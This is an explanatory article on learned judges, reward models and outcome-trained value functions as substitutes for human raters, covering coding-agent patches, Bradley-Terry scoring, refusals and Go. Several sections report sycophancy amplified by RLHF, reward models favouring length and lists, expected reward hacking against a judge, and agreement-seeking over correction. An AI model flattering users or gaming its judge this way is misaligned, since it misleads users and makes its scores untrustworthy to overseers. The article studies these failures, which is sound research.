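# Learned judges in place of human raters: when predicted outcomes can be used to evaluate AI behaviour

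## What is a learned judge, and whom would it replace?

A learned judge is a neural network that takes in a record of what an AI system did, such as an answer to a question, some computer code or a robot's camera footage, and returns a score or a verdict. There are two main kinds. A comparison-trained reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs, while an outcome-trained judge learns from what happened afterwards, such as whether the robot finished its task or a software project kept the code. Either kind could take over work from human raters, who score or compare AI behaviour for an evaluator, the person or organisation whose aims the verdict should serve. The evaluator would still have to decide what counts as good behaviour.

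*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists testing, training and selection as the uses of a judge for coding agents, which are AI systems that edit a program's files and run commands by themselves. In testing, developers use the scores to compare two versions of a system. In training, they adjust the system's policy, its way of choosing actions, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Selection happens while the system is in use. In best-of-N selection, the system makes N attempts at one task and keeps the one with the highest score. A wrong score does more harm in training, where it can change how the system behaves from then on, than in selection, where it spoils one result.

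### Why developers want fewer human raters

The most obvious reason to replace human raters is the time they take. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on professional tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare the results with a human professional's work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, and a single comparison took over an hour. The main results used nine comparisons per task for each AI model over 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly two thousand hours of professional time per model (less if one sitting covered several models). The researchers also trained a grading model to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, but the researchers still recommend using experts.

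A company cannot always get work reviewed fast enough, even if it can pay for reviewers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company where AI writes code faster than people can check it. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier. Falling short of the thoroughness they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%, and 56% felt more drained by reviewing than before. These developers review code to protect a product rather than to produce training data, but a company that hires raters for its AI needs the same scarce attention.

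Raters can also become less consistent over a long campaign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets by sentiment. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students gave the same label in increasingly long runs, as people do when they stop paying attention. Tiredness may not be the main cause, though. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels came more than a day apart, and the late batches also ran into the students' deadlines. Labelling tweets is very different from judging AI behaviour, so the study is best taken as evidence that raters' standards can shift during a campaign, whatever the cause.

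Raters also disagree for reasons other than fatigue. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often make up an opinion on the spot because someone asked for one. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the paper's data reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But disagreement depends as much on the question as on the rater. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, the grading criteria were factual checks, such as a computed value or a required field, and human raters agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. With criteria this clear-cut, a learned judge can save time and money, but there is almost no human disagreement for it to remove.

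Even a competent rater cannot judge some work by looking at it. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that corrected the intended fault but would also have worsened how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after adding the code. An outcome-trained judge is most attractive for such work, because a record of what happened later can contain facts that no rater had when giving the verdict.

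### Aim, verdict and outcome

The terms "score" and "ground truth" tend to obscure the differences between three things: the evaluator's aim, the rater's verdict, and the recorded outcome, which is whatever measurement the developer uses as the training label. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction for predictive models that advise doctors, social workers and other decision-makers. It uses Y* for the target people care about, which no dataset contains, and Y for the recorded stand-in that a model learns to predict, and it treats the human's own decision as a further variable. For example, a hospital may care about medical need (Y*) but train its model on the cost of care (Y). The framework doesn't cover systems that generate text or code, but the distinction is easy to apply to them. A comparison-trained reward model predicts the rater's verdict,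 while an outcome-trained judge predicts the recorded outcome. Neither predicts the aim directly, so greater accuracy helps only to the extent that the verdict or outcome follows the aim.

Suppose a user complains that a calendar program shows meetings an hour late after the clocks change. A coding agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the program's files, and submits it as a pull request, a request that the project adopt the changes. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, may then merge the patch into the main version. The company that built the agent is the evaluator, and it wants the calendar to show this user the right time. Its rater might see two patches side by side and choose one. The outcome it records might be the merge or code survival, which Wang and colleagues define as the share of the agent's added or modified lines that remain in the merged version. If the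 agent wrote 40 lines and 30 remain, survival is 0.75. Other researchers use the same word for lines that stay unmodified after the merge. In the table below, survival means that the agent's lines get into the program and stay there. The cases are invented.

| What happened to the patch | Rater likes it | Maintainer merges | Agent's code survives | User's problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It corrects the spring clock change only, and nobody checks autumn | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
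| It is correct but ignores the project's coding conventions | No | No | No | It would have been |
| It is correct, and a later redesign replaces the whole calendar | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It reads well but breaks the program's reminders | Yes | No | No | No |
| The maintainer deletes it and puts a fix of their own in the same pull request | No | Yes | No | Yes, by a person |

Most of these rows have counterparts in real projects. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems taken from their own projects. About half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others fell short on style and conventions. (The agents, from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to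 revise their work after comments.) Wang and colleagues note that users sometimes undo an agent's changes, or add fixes of their own, before a merge. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed agent-written lines after the merge and treated later changes as neutral. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed such code, while improvements and new features made up 38.3%, so the lines that disappeared were often good code.

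### A merge is also somebody's opinion

Outcomes and ratings are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because a merge is itself a human decision. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without saying who wrote them, and the maintainers accepted 68%. Even a decision with real consequences for the project can depend on which maintainer makes it and when.

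Merges depend on more than the code, too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined five repositories in which 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of people's were merged. Among pull requests approved by someone other than the author, the rates were 95% and 96%. Much of the overall gap came from people merging their own work without approval. In one project, the same code deletion was merged under a human author's name but stalled under a bot account. A judge trained on these merges could therefore learn a good deal about who has permission to merge.

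A merge also doesn't prove that a person looked at the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), GitHub's review agent can approve a pull request, while Anthropic's review agents only comment.

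So the difference is one of degree. A rater gives a verdict because someone asked for one, whereas a maintainer decides whether to merge code that the project will then have to maintain, and often knows more about the program. These are reasons to trust the merge somewhat more. Whether code survives for several months depends on many people's later decisions, and whether a calendar turns out to be correct in autumn hardly depends on opinion at all. Guerdan and colleagues describe the same unclear boundary in employment, where a supervisor's performance review can serve as the recorded proxy for job performance.

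### Language models that simply receive a prompt

Many developers don't train a judge. They give a general-purpose language model a piece of work and grading criteria and ask it for a mark, a method called "LLM-as-a-judge". Because nobody has fitted the model to raters' verdicts or recorded outcomes for that task, its mark isn't specifically an estimate of either. The mark depends on the model's general training and the wording of the request. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, complains that the people who study reward models, trained evaluation metrics and prompted graders work on nearly the same problem but seldom cite one another.

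Gehrmann compared the approaches directly on one task, judging whether the content of a summary could be traced to the article it summarised. A network trained on human labels for this task reached a correlation of 0.59 with the raters, and the best prompted model reached 0.50. Two of the prompted models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that their judgements match those of people.

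Newer models still give mixed results as graders. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models' marks on up to 56 student projects, each scored out of 100, with a teaching assistant's marks. Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks differed from the assistant's by 13.9 points on average, and GPT-6 Sol's by 48.1. Results also depend on how the model is asked to grade. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ordering of work and the human ordering was 0.200 when the model scored against a rubric and 0.375 when it compared pieces directly. On the factual checks in *MKA*, however, an automated rater agreed with people 96.2% of the time. Prompted grading seems to do well when the criteria require little judgement.

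Prompted graders can also be slow. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 took 17 seconds to label one stretch of agent work, while their small trained judge took 1.1 seconds, although they timed only ten examples. They also used o3 to label much of the trained judge's training data.

Any judge can be good at ranking work but bad at scoring it at the right level, or the reverse. On the student projects, Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the teaching assistant's, 0.74, but were 41 points too low on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's marks were only 6 points too low on average, but their correlation was 0.46. For judges that predict success or failure, there is a standard measure of each ability.

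AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match actual success rates, so that about 80% of the patches it scores at 0.8 succeed. Halving a calibrated judge's scores leaves its AUC unchanged but makes its probabilities too low. A developer who wants to accept any patch above 0.9 without further checks needs a calibrated judge. Best-of-N selection only requires the judge to rank attempts at the same task correctly. AUC is usually calculated across all tasks, so a judge can have a respectable AUC because it distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, and still choose badly among eight attempts at the calendar fix.

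### Observability, horizon and goal specification

Whether any of these scores follows the evaluator's aim depends heavily on three conditions.

Observability is how much of the behaviour and its results a rater or judge can see, or a label can record. A rater who reads the changed lines without running the calendar cannot see the hour it displays. The trained judge of Wang and colleagues accepts about 64,000 tokens (word fragments) and drops the beginning of anything longer, including the user's request. A tenth of their records are longer than roughly 69,000 tokens. The label is also limited, since a merge does not record what appeared on the user's screen. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that washes a cup. The robot may complete every motion and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own observable test.

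Horizon is the time, or the number of steps, between a behaviour and the result that matters. A maintainer may merge the calendar patch the same afternoon, but problems with the code can take longer to appear. *Will It Survive?* found that, among lines of code that someone eventually modified, the median time to modification was about 40 days. The user may have to wait half a year for the next clock change.

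Goal specification is the choice of which measurement stands for the aim. Choosing between merges and survival is only the first step, because the result also depends on what is counted. Rahman and colleagues give an example with 100 pull requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91% when measured by lines and 1% when measured by pull requests. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), they tested such choices on 854,139 real lines. For Devin, a coding agent that works largely on its own, 15 of 22 ways of comparing across projects showed its code changing sooner than human code when the analysis treated every line as independent, but 3 did when it allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

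## What does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

Training a reward model on human comparisons means the developer doesn't have to choose between merges, survival and other measurements, or at least passes that choice to someone else. Raters only have to pick the output they prefer, without explaining why. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for collecting judgements this way, which is that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at writing down what makes it acceptable.

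### From choices to scores

Suppose a user asks an AI system what is wrong with their short story. The system writes two replies, and a rater picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices across many requests and uses them to train the reward model, r, to score any reply, including those no rater has seen. The developer can then use the scores for selection or training.

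Most developers connect the numbers to the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. If raters choose reply A over reply B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the matching gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101.1 and 100. If raters also choose B over C 75% of the time, C's score should be 1.1 below B's and 2.2 below A's. The formula then predicts that raters would choose A over C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Real raters' choices may not match this prediction, in which case training finds the scores that fit all the comparisons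 best.

Training chooses the scores that minimise the average penalty over the recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score. If raters pick A over B three times out of four, the average penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.56 when A's score is 1.1 higher and 0.80 when it is 3 higher. The quarter of choices that went to B keep the gap from growing beyond about 1.1.

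Developers usually train the policy to maximise the score minus a second penalty for drifting from the original system, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), up to a common factor, where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. If the system originally wrote A and B equally often, the ratio becomes 3 to 1 at β = 1 and 9 to 1 at β = 2. Training amplifies a mistaken gap in scores in the same way, and heavy training can eventually make replies worse while their scores still rise.

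### What the choices can recover

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates a theorem about raters who compare whole runs of behaviour, such as two attempts by a robot to wash a cup. A run's return is the total reward it earns over all its steps. In the ideal case, where raters observe everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with a known amount of noise, unlimited comparisons determine every run's return up to an additive constant. This is because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, and knowing the differences between all pairs of runs leaves only a constant shared by every return undetermined.

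The comparisons may not show how much each step contributed, because credit can be divided among the steps in different ways without changing any run's total. This doesn't affect which policy is best, since that depends only on the totals and stays the same if a constant is added to all of them.

The guarantee assumes that the rater sees all of the behaviour, since raters who see only part of it can end up rewarding whatever looks good. It also assumes a single rater with stable standards, whose mistakes follow the formula. The scores are useful to the evaluator only if the rater's verdicts reflect the evaluator's aim. Lang and colleagues regard the formula as an optimistic simplification and say that people don't choose as it assumes.

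The formula assumes that raters make fewer errors as the difference in quality grows, so a consistent preference is treated as a large difference. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the version of a reply with a tidier heading, but only 60% prefer a correct reply to one with a serious factual error, because many miss the error. The score gap is 2.9 for the heading and 0.4 for the correct fact. These scores accurately describe how people chose but are a poor guide to how much each difference matters.

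### Whose taste?

Raters also want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a reward model fitted to comparisons with hidden context ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of being preferred to another reply from the pool.

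Borda count can overturn a majority preference. Suppose 55% of raters rank blunt criticism of the short story first, tactful criticism second and pure praise last. The other 45% rank tact first, praise second and bluntness last. The blunt reply beats each of the others 55% of the time. The tactful reply beats the blunt one 45% of the time and praise 100% of the time, an average of 72.5%, so it gets the highest score even though most raters prefer the blunt reply. If the developer removes praise from the pool, the blunt reply scores highest. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count is attractive because it finds compromises no group strongly objects to, and that the standard complaint is that it favours bland answers. They also warn that near-copies of one answer in the pool can change the scores, and language models often produce near-copies.

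A different problem arises when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. In an example with invented numbers, 80% of users value a reply with the grant information at 9 and one without it at 10, while the other 20% value the reply with it at 10 and the one without it at 0. Including the information gives a higher average value, 9.2 rather than 8. But four out of five choices favour the reply without it, so the reward model scores the informative reply 1.4 lower.

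More raters would not help here, because a choice doesn't record how much the person cares. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that one comparison per user can never reveal the average benefit across users. It studies how many times developers would have to ask the same person to make the same kind of comparison, since the consistency of the answers gives some indication of how much the person cares. The person's state may also change between comparisons, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats as a separate bias that the reward model can learn and training can amplify.

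### Length, lists and agreement

Reward models learn some superficial preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery) while keeping the rest as constant as they could. They then compared the choices of reward models and prompted graders with the majority choice of three human raters. The models chose the reply with list formatting 89.5% of the time and the longer reply 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

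The 39.4% disagreement came from deliberately difficult pairs, so it is not an error rate for ordinary use. The models' preference for lists was a smaller problem than it looks, because people liked lists too. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters picked the structured reply 65.5% of the time when only one reply was structured, but picked the one with jargon only 54.4% of the time. A slight preference among raters may therefore have become a strong one in the models' scores. The researchers added training examples in which the exaggerated version lost, which reduced overall disagreement to 32.5%, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

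Flattery is part of a wider problem called sycophancy, in which an AI system agrees with a user it should correct. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection made the system more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

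A reward model might favour a wrong answer simply because it can't identify the right one. To rule this out, *One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often a reward model that initially favoured the right answer switched after the user suggested a wrong one. On multiple-choice school mathematics, the five reward models tested switched between 25% and 87% of the time, so the choice of reward model matters.

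There is weaker evidence that human raters are to blame for a reward model's preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an automated grader to measure agreement in three sets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest where the user was right. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to favour agreement even where the user is wrong.

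Much depends on who rates the replies. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries to study differences in values. Shapira and colleagues had guessed that people who rate replies to their own prompts would reward agreement more, because they may hold the misconception in the prompt themselves. The contrast fits that guess, though the two datasets differ in many other ways.

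### Users and reward models disagree about refusals

Reward models can also be compared with the judgments of people who receive a chatbot's replies. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to play users with either a harmless or a malicious motive, and collected 3,840 ratings of a chatbot's replies. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance. In between were refusals with an explanation, refusals with an offer of related help, and "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable detail and without mentioning a refusal. Among the replies that withheld something, participants liked partial compliance best. It caused less than half the loss of goodwill that a flat refusal did.

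The researchers then scored the same five kinds of reply with five widely used reward models and a prompted GPT-4o. These models often scored partial compliance lowest among the forms of refusal, whatever the user's motive. Several gave flat refusals the top score when the motive was malicious. The models also differed on requests that looked openly harmful, where two reward models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive and others ranked it lower.

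This doesn't prove the reward models wrong. Participants liked full compliance best, even when playing someone malicious, so a company that cares about safety could not simply adopt their ratings. Participants may also have liked partial compliance partly because it hides the refusal, and an evaluator who values honesty might object to that. They were all in the United States, were playing roles and saw single replies written in advance. Still, most of these scores would have misled a developer who wanted to know how users experience refusals, even though the reward models had learned from raters' choices.

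### Work that has no outcome to record

Despite these faults, human judgement is the only available source of labels for some work. No later event shows whether a letter of condolence was tactful or a moral argument was sound. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* about research on how to govern and align AI, much of which cannot practically be checked against results.

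A rater's choice between two letters doesn't show the reason for it. The rater may have cared about warmth or about brevity. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained judges using the one- or two-sentence explanations raters had given for their choices. A copy of the judge that could read the explanation gave word-by-word guidance to a copy that could not. On subjective tasks, judges trained this way were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than judges trained only on whether their final verdict matched the rater's.

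People can also agree about the quality of an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) builds on this idea. It collects critiques of positions in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and other fields. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is, how strongly it counts against that target and how good it is overall. One position is an argument that a moral duty follows from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Experts gave overall ratings of 0 to 0.05 to a critique objecting that the first premise already contains an "ought", because that premise only reports a belief. Claude Opus 4 gave the same critique 0.9. A critique that instead located the hidden "ought" in the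 second premise got expert ratings of 0.95 to 1.

In a trial with 52 critiques, four to six experts rated independently and then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, after which only three large disagreements remained. By August 2026 the dataset held 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. According to the research group Epoch AI, the dataset's creators estimated that, because the ratings are noisy, a judge could realistically reach a correlation of at most about 0.85 with the experts.

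*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, on these ratings. The model reads a position and a critique and assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Its score is the average of the digits, weighted by probability. Training moves probability towards digits near the expert's rating. The Bradley-Terry formula isn't needed because the expert has already supplied a number. Ratings of 0.1 and 0.9 also show how strongly the expert prefers one critique to another, which a single choice between them would not.

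The developers measured how often the judge put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the expert's ratings. Across five splits of the data, training closed about half the gap in error between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data, and to 0.053 after twelve. Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. In one test set, the original model scored 29% of the worthless AI-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, while the trained judge scored none of them that high. The gains remained when the critiques were reworded, which is evidence against the judge having merely learned to spot an AI's prose style, though subtler cues could also remain after rewording.

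One expert, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the critiques in the full dataset. This is close to the single rater in the theory and avoids the problem of averaging different raters' tastes, but it also means that the judge's standards are largely one person's. The judge's developers have not yet trained an AI system against it, and they expect reward hacking when they do.

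## How is a network trained to predict outcomes, and what does its score mean?

When later events show whether a piece of work succeeded, a developer can use those outcomes to train a judge without hiring raters. For example, the company behind the calendar agent could save every patch the agent writes, wait a month, and record a 1 if the maintainers have merged the patch and a 0 if they have not. Each record is a pair (x, Y), where x is what the judge will receive, such as the user's complaint and the changed lines, and Y is the recorded outcome. The developer then trains a network f so that its score f(x) is close to Y across all the records.

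Developers usually measure how close the prediction f(x) is to the outcome Y in one of two ways. Squared error is (f(x) − Y)². Cross-entropy is −log f(x) when the patch succeeded and −log(1 − f(x)) when it failed, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose ten patches give the judge the same input and the maintainers merged seven of them. A score of 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.21 and an average cross-entropy of 0.61, while a score of 0.9 gives 0.25 and 0.76. Both averages are lowest at 0.7, the share that succeeded. With enough data and a flexible enough network, f(x) therefore approaches E[Y | x], the average outcome among cases with the same input. When the outcome is yes or no, this average is the probability of a yes.

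Training on human comparisons also uses a cross-entropy penalty, in this case for predicting which of two replies a rater picks. Only the difference between two scores from this training matters. A network trained on outcomes instead produces scores that are each a forecast, which anyone can check by counting how often the outcome occurs among cases with similar scores.

The forecast averages over everything the input leaves out. Suppose the judge doesn't receive the submitter's name, and maintainers merge 95% of a colleague's patches of this kind but 45% of a bot's. If the two are equally common, the right score is 0.7, although that is 25 percentage points away from the merge rate for either. In practice, a judge also rarely receives the same input twice, so it has to generalise from similar cases, and its scores can be far off on unfamiliar ones.

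### Scoring unfinished work

The same method can train a network to judge unfinished work. The developer cuts off a finished solution to a mathematics problem after each step and labels every partial version 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A sound first step therefore gets a 0 when the solver makes a mistake later, but the same step gets a 1 in solutions that succeed. If twenty solutions share an opening and twelve of them reach the right answer, the score with the lowest penalty for that opening is 0.6. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) proved this for squared error in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. The trained network is called a value function, which estimates the chance of eventual success from the present point.

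The value of unfinished work is different from its correctness so far. In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the opening 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, but the remaining 13, 10 and 13 cannot make 24. The opening 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. A judge of correctness should give both openings full marks, while a value function should give the first a 0. Yu and colleagues trained a value function on final results in this game and used it to drop unpromising partial solutions while the solver worked. The solver then succeeded on 78.7% of puzzles, compared with 11% when it wrote out its single most likely solution and 11.7% when it took a majority vote over 100 attempts.

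The change in value after an action measures how much the action contributed. If an action raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, its "advantage" is 0.1. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. One network predicts what each possible action would lead to, another estimates the value of that result, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

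### The score depends on who finishes the work

The correct output of a value function depends on which policy continues from the current point. Suppose a half-finished solution has reduced a geometry problem to a difficult integral. A strong solver might reach the right answer from there in eight attempts out of ten, and a weak solver in three, so the correct value of the same text is 0.8 for the strong solver and 0.3 for the weak one. A judge trained on the strong solver's attempts should learn to give 0.8, because E[Y | x] averages over whatever the data-collecting policy did next. If the developer then uses that judge to guide the weak solver, its score for this solution is 0.5 too high, even though training worked perfectly.

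*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates this mismatch from ordinary prediction error. If the judge in the example gives 0.85, its error for the weak solver is 0.55. Of that, 0.05 is error in predicting the strong solver's results, and the other 0.5 comes from the change of solver. More data from the strong solver can remove only the 0.05. The researchers tested a trained judge on a small model, letting the model finish each partial solution 16 times to measure how often it really succeeded from there. The judge's scores were too high on average, and more so on an unfamiliar set of problems. Their remedy is to train several judges and give more weight to the ones that predict lower scores.

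Best-of-N selection only requires the scores to rank solutions correctly, so overestimates matter less there than when a developer uses the scores to decide how many attempts to make at a problem, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) proposes. But changing the solver can also change the ranking. Suppose another partial solution takes a long but elementary route, which the strong solver completes correctly 70% of the time and the weak one 60%. A judge trained on the strong solver scores the integral higher, 0.8 to 0.7, even though the weak solver would succeed twice as often on the elementary route.

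The problem returns whenever training changes the policy, because the value function was fitted to an earlier version. Developers usually keep retraining the value function. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, instead gave the judge a list of questions the current policy had recently attempted, with the results. The judge uses this record to predict whether the policy will succeed on a new question, before the policy has written anything. In the first pass through the training data, the judge's AUC was 0.88 to 0.89 for the three language models tested, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for an ordinary value function. Over the whole of training the gap was smaller, and for one model it almost disappeared (0.904 against 0.898).

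### Go as the clean case

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the best-known network of this kind, the value network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network took a board position and predicted who would win. The label was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and training minimised the squared error between prediction and label. With these labels, a score of 0.6 stands for an 80% chance of winning, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

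Ideally the network would have predicted the result of perfect play, but nobody can compute that for Go. Instead, the researchers trained it to predict the result when their strongest policy played both sides. AlphaGo played better with values from this policy than with values from a weaker one that imitated human experts.

The researchers first trained the network on every position from complete human games. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share a label, the game's winner, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. They then had the strong policy play millions of games against itself and took one position from each, 30 million in all. The error was then 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones. Partial solutions taken from the same mathematical solution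 also share a label, so a thousand solutions of thirty steps each contain far less information than thirty thousand separate results.

The finished network predicted outcomes nearly as accurately as playing a position out many times with the strong policy, and used 15,000 times less computation. AlphaGo combined the network's scores with quick simulated games and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil.

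Go suits outcome training unusually well. Both players see the whole board, the network receives it as input, and the rules determine who won. A game ends after a few hundred moves, and a computer can play as many games as the developer needs. Winning is the entire aim, so the recorded outcome is exactly what the evaluator cares about. The remaining concerns are how accurately the network predicts and whether an opponent will seek out positions it misjudges.

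### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

School mathematics also has clear outcomes, because an answer key settles whether an answer is right. But a student who wants an explanation needs correct working too, and the key doesn't record whether the working is correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of labels for final answers and labels for individual steps. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One judge learned from labels showing whether the final answer was right, with the same label copied to every step. Another learned from people who had marked the first major mistake, if any, in 1,560 solutions.

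The outcome-trained judge agreed with human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, but with labels of whether the final answer was correct, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the network than working out the answer. Suppose a faulty step appears in 100 solutions, ten of which reach the right answer by luck. Those ten are labelled 1, but the judge cannot easily tell them from the other ninety, so it gives all 100 a score of about 0.1. A person checking the steps would also have rejected all 100.

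Training a policy directly on final answers does not average in this way. The researchers had the model write many solutions, kept those with the right answer, and trained the model on them, so a solution that was right by luck counted as a full success. They then measured "trace error", the share of right answers with at least one wrong step in the working. Training directly on final answers gave a trace error of 12.4% at best, against 3.8% for the best process-based method, which used the human step labels. When the outcome-trained judge chose which solutions to train on, trace error fell to 5.5%. One faulty solution, about a man who uses six face masks a day, contains the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reaches the correct total of 12 for two days.

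These percentages are rough. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The models also had different starting points, since the one with 12.4% had seen only a handful of worked examples, while the one with 3.8% had first learned to imitate thousands of human-written solutions. A model that imitated those solutions and then trained on final answers reached 3.7% when an outcome-trained judge chose among its attempts. Good human reasoning in the training data may therefore have mattered as much as the step labels.

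In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a harder set of problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and used them to train a large judge, whose score for a solution is the probability that every step is right. (Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.6.) To compare step labels fairly with outcome labels, they then used the large judge in place of human labellers and trained small judges on identical sets of solutions. They trained some on the large judge's labels for each step, some on its labels for whole solutions, and some on a check of the final answer. Each small judge then picked the best of 500 attempts at a problem, and the pick was graded only on its final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions came second and answer checks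 third.

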